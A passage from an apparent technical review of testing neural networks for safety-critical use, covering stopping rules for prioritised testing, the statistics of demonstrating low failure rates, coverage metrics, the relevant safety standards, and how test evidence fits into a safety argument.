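The cost-based rule AdaStop does. Shen and colleagues compared it with several alternatives on a CIFAR-10 network that misclassified 1,196 of 10,000 test images, ranking the images by DeepGini:

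| Testing stops when | Share of images labelled | Share of failures found |
|---|---|---|
| fewer than 5% of the last 20 labels reveal a failure | 23.5% | 79.0% |
| 50 labels in a row reveal no failure | 32.9% | 90.1% |
| 100 labels in a row reveal no failure | 56.1% | 98.8% |
| a confidence limit for the recent failure rate falls below 5% | 60.3% | 99.0% |

The rule in the first row depends less on how much a developer values finding a failure than it appears to. In a window of 20 labels, "fewer than 5%" and "fewer than 1%" both mean no failures. Shen and colleagues found that testing stopped at the same point for thresholds from 1% to 5%. They attribute this to sharp drops in the failure rate, but the window size is enough to explain it. A developer who values a failure at 100 labels would therefore stop no later than one who values it at 20. Twenty random inputs without a failure are also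 consistent with a failure rate as high as 14%.

When this rule stopped the test, 251 failures remained among about 7,650 unlabelled images, a rate of 3.3%. The researchers could count them only because CIFAR-10 already has labels. In practice, a team would have to label a random sample of the remaining images to estimate the rate.

A team that wants to demonstrate reliability needs a rule based on the failure rate itself. Under the international safety standard IEC 61508, engineers state the probability that a safety function fails dangerously when the system needs it. If tests are independent and follow the operational profile, a team can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p after n tests without a failure, where

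(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly n = 3/p.

If no test fails, a limit of 1% takes 299 tests and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. If one test fails, the 1% limit takes 473. The team has to set the plan beforehand, because stopping when the results look good overstates the confidence.

To show that the network meets a target of one failure in a million inputs, the team would need about three million random tests without a failure. Labelling them would cost roughly 39 to 78 million dollars at the price that Kim and colleagues estimated for Hyundai's road images. Ranking can find failures that show the network misses the target, but if it finds none, the team still needs the large random sample.

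### Two statements about coverage

Chih-Hong Cheng and colleagues have made seemingly conflicting claims about the value of coverage. Their 2018 paper on dependability metrics states that coverage of road conditions and of neuron combinations "reflects" completeness and correctness. Their 2022 paper on monitor corners states that coverage metrics and the test orderings based on them are "not property-oriented". It explains this only for the orderings, stating that prioritising tests in this way has no direct relation to dependability attributes.

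The two statements are compatible if read narrowly, because one is about measuring a data set and the other is about ordering tests. If images fill 9 of 21 cells in a table of road conditions, the data are incomplete regardless of the order in which people label the images.

The broader reading does produce a conflict. An image that fills three empty cells makes the data more complete than one that fills none, so ordering tests by coverage is directly related to completeness. The 2018 paper counts completeness as a dependability attribute, although it is not on the list by Avižienis and colleagues, which includes reliability and safety. The 2022 statement is reasonable if it refers only to attributes of the system's service, but too strong if it also includes attributes of the data.

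The 2018 paper gives weaker evidence of correctness, because a filled cell doesn't show that the network's answer is right. The paper also suggests discounting a performance score for missing scenarios, and says coverage could be the discount factor. Multiplying 98% accuracy by 43% coverage, for example, gives about 42%. This score penalizes incomplete data but isn't a probability of success, because it ignores how often the missing combinations occur. O'Brien and colleagues' weights provide that information.

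Completeness in the 2018 paper is also a property of the training data, so a test set with full coverage can't establish completeness. Such a test set can still show how the network behaves in scenarios that the training data lack.

The 2022 method is more closely linked to safety than coverage is, because it searches for regions where the network extrapolates and the monitor raises no alarm. But it doesn't measure how often inputs fall in those regions, so a thousand wrong answers, each from a different region, could add almost nothing to the failure rate or a great deal.

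### What standards ask for

Older safety standards allow both approaches. Cheng and colleagues wrote in 2018 that ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, requires safety-relevant components, including those based on neural networks, to demonstrably meet their safety goals. DO-178C, the aircraft software equivalent, requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for the most critical programs. Cheng and colleagues warned that applying MC/DC directly to a neural network could make the number of branches grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

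Two other automotive documents cover problems that ordinary functional safety does not. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a network misreading a snowy sign while all its hardware works. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles.

Testing guidance has adopted neuron coverage, though cautiously. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (ISO, 2020) is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. It lists neuron, threshold, sign-change, value-change, sign-sign and layer coverage, and has a separate section on how effective these measures are. It also lists combinatorial testing among the methods that don't need access to the network's internals.

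The newer ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 contains requirements as well as guidance. ISO (2025) describes its approach as risk-based, meaning that testers choose tests based on the risks of an AI system. This is closer to the reasoning behind property-oriented testing than to a fixed coverage target. But according to SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), the document also explains how to use established coverage measures and addresses testing of both data quality and models. A company could therefore use coverage or distance under this specification, as long as the choice follows from an identified risk.

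The European aviation regulator EASA published a roadmap in 2020 that envisaged approving systems to assist human crews by 2025 and fully autonomous commercial flights by 2035. According to Valentin, the first guidance followed in 2021 and mainly covered trustworthiness analysis, assurance of the learning process and the data, explainability, and measures to reduce the remaining safety risk. A high score on one test metric would address only part of this guidance.

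### Where each result fits in a safety argument

A safety argument is a structured case that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. For a network that reads road signs, the results of testing could support these claims:

| Claim | Suitable evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The tests exercised the listed internal states | neuron coverage | whether those states matter for failures |
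| The data contain the listed combinations of conditions | combinatorial coverage | conditions that nobody listed, and whether the answers are right |
| The team examined the danger of unwarned extrapolation | tests far from the training data, including monitor corners | how often such inputs occur, and failures close to the data |
| Developers looked for likely failures and repaired their causes | tests ranked by uncertainty, then new tests after retraining | how many failures remain |
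| The network fails rarely enough in use | a random or correctly reweighted sample from use | very rare failures, and later changes in use |

Only the last row gives a failure probability. Neither full neuron coverage nor a list of the 500 strangest images with correct answers supports a claim such as "fewer than one failure in 1,000 inputs".

Distance tests can help estimate that probability if the team samples them properly. Suppose 1% of inputs in use are more than a certain distance from the training data, and the team labels 500 random inputs from that group without finding a failure. With 95% confidence, the failure rate in the group is below 0.6%, so the group adds less than 0.006 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The team still has to sample the other 99% of inputs to estimate the overall rate.

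The probability also has to be for the right kind of failure. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise distinguishes reliability from safety. Misreading one parking sign in 100 may be acceptable, but missing one pedestrian in 100 is not. The argument therefore needs separate limits for harmful failures and evidence of whether a map, a second sensor or the driver would catch a mistake before it causes harm.

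Once the cars are on the road, the team can also use distance scores to detect changes in the operational profile without labels. If 1% of inputs were far from the training data when the team estimated the failure rate, and 5% are a year later, the profile has changed. The old estimate may no longer hold, and the team should draw a new sample.
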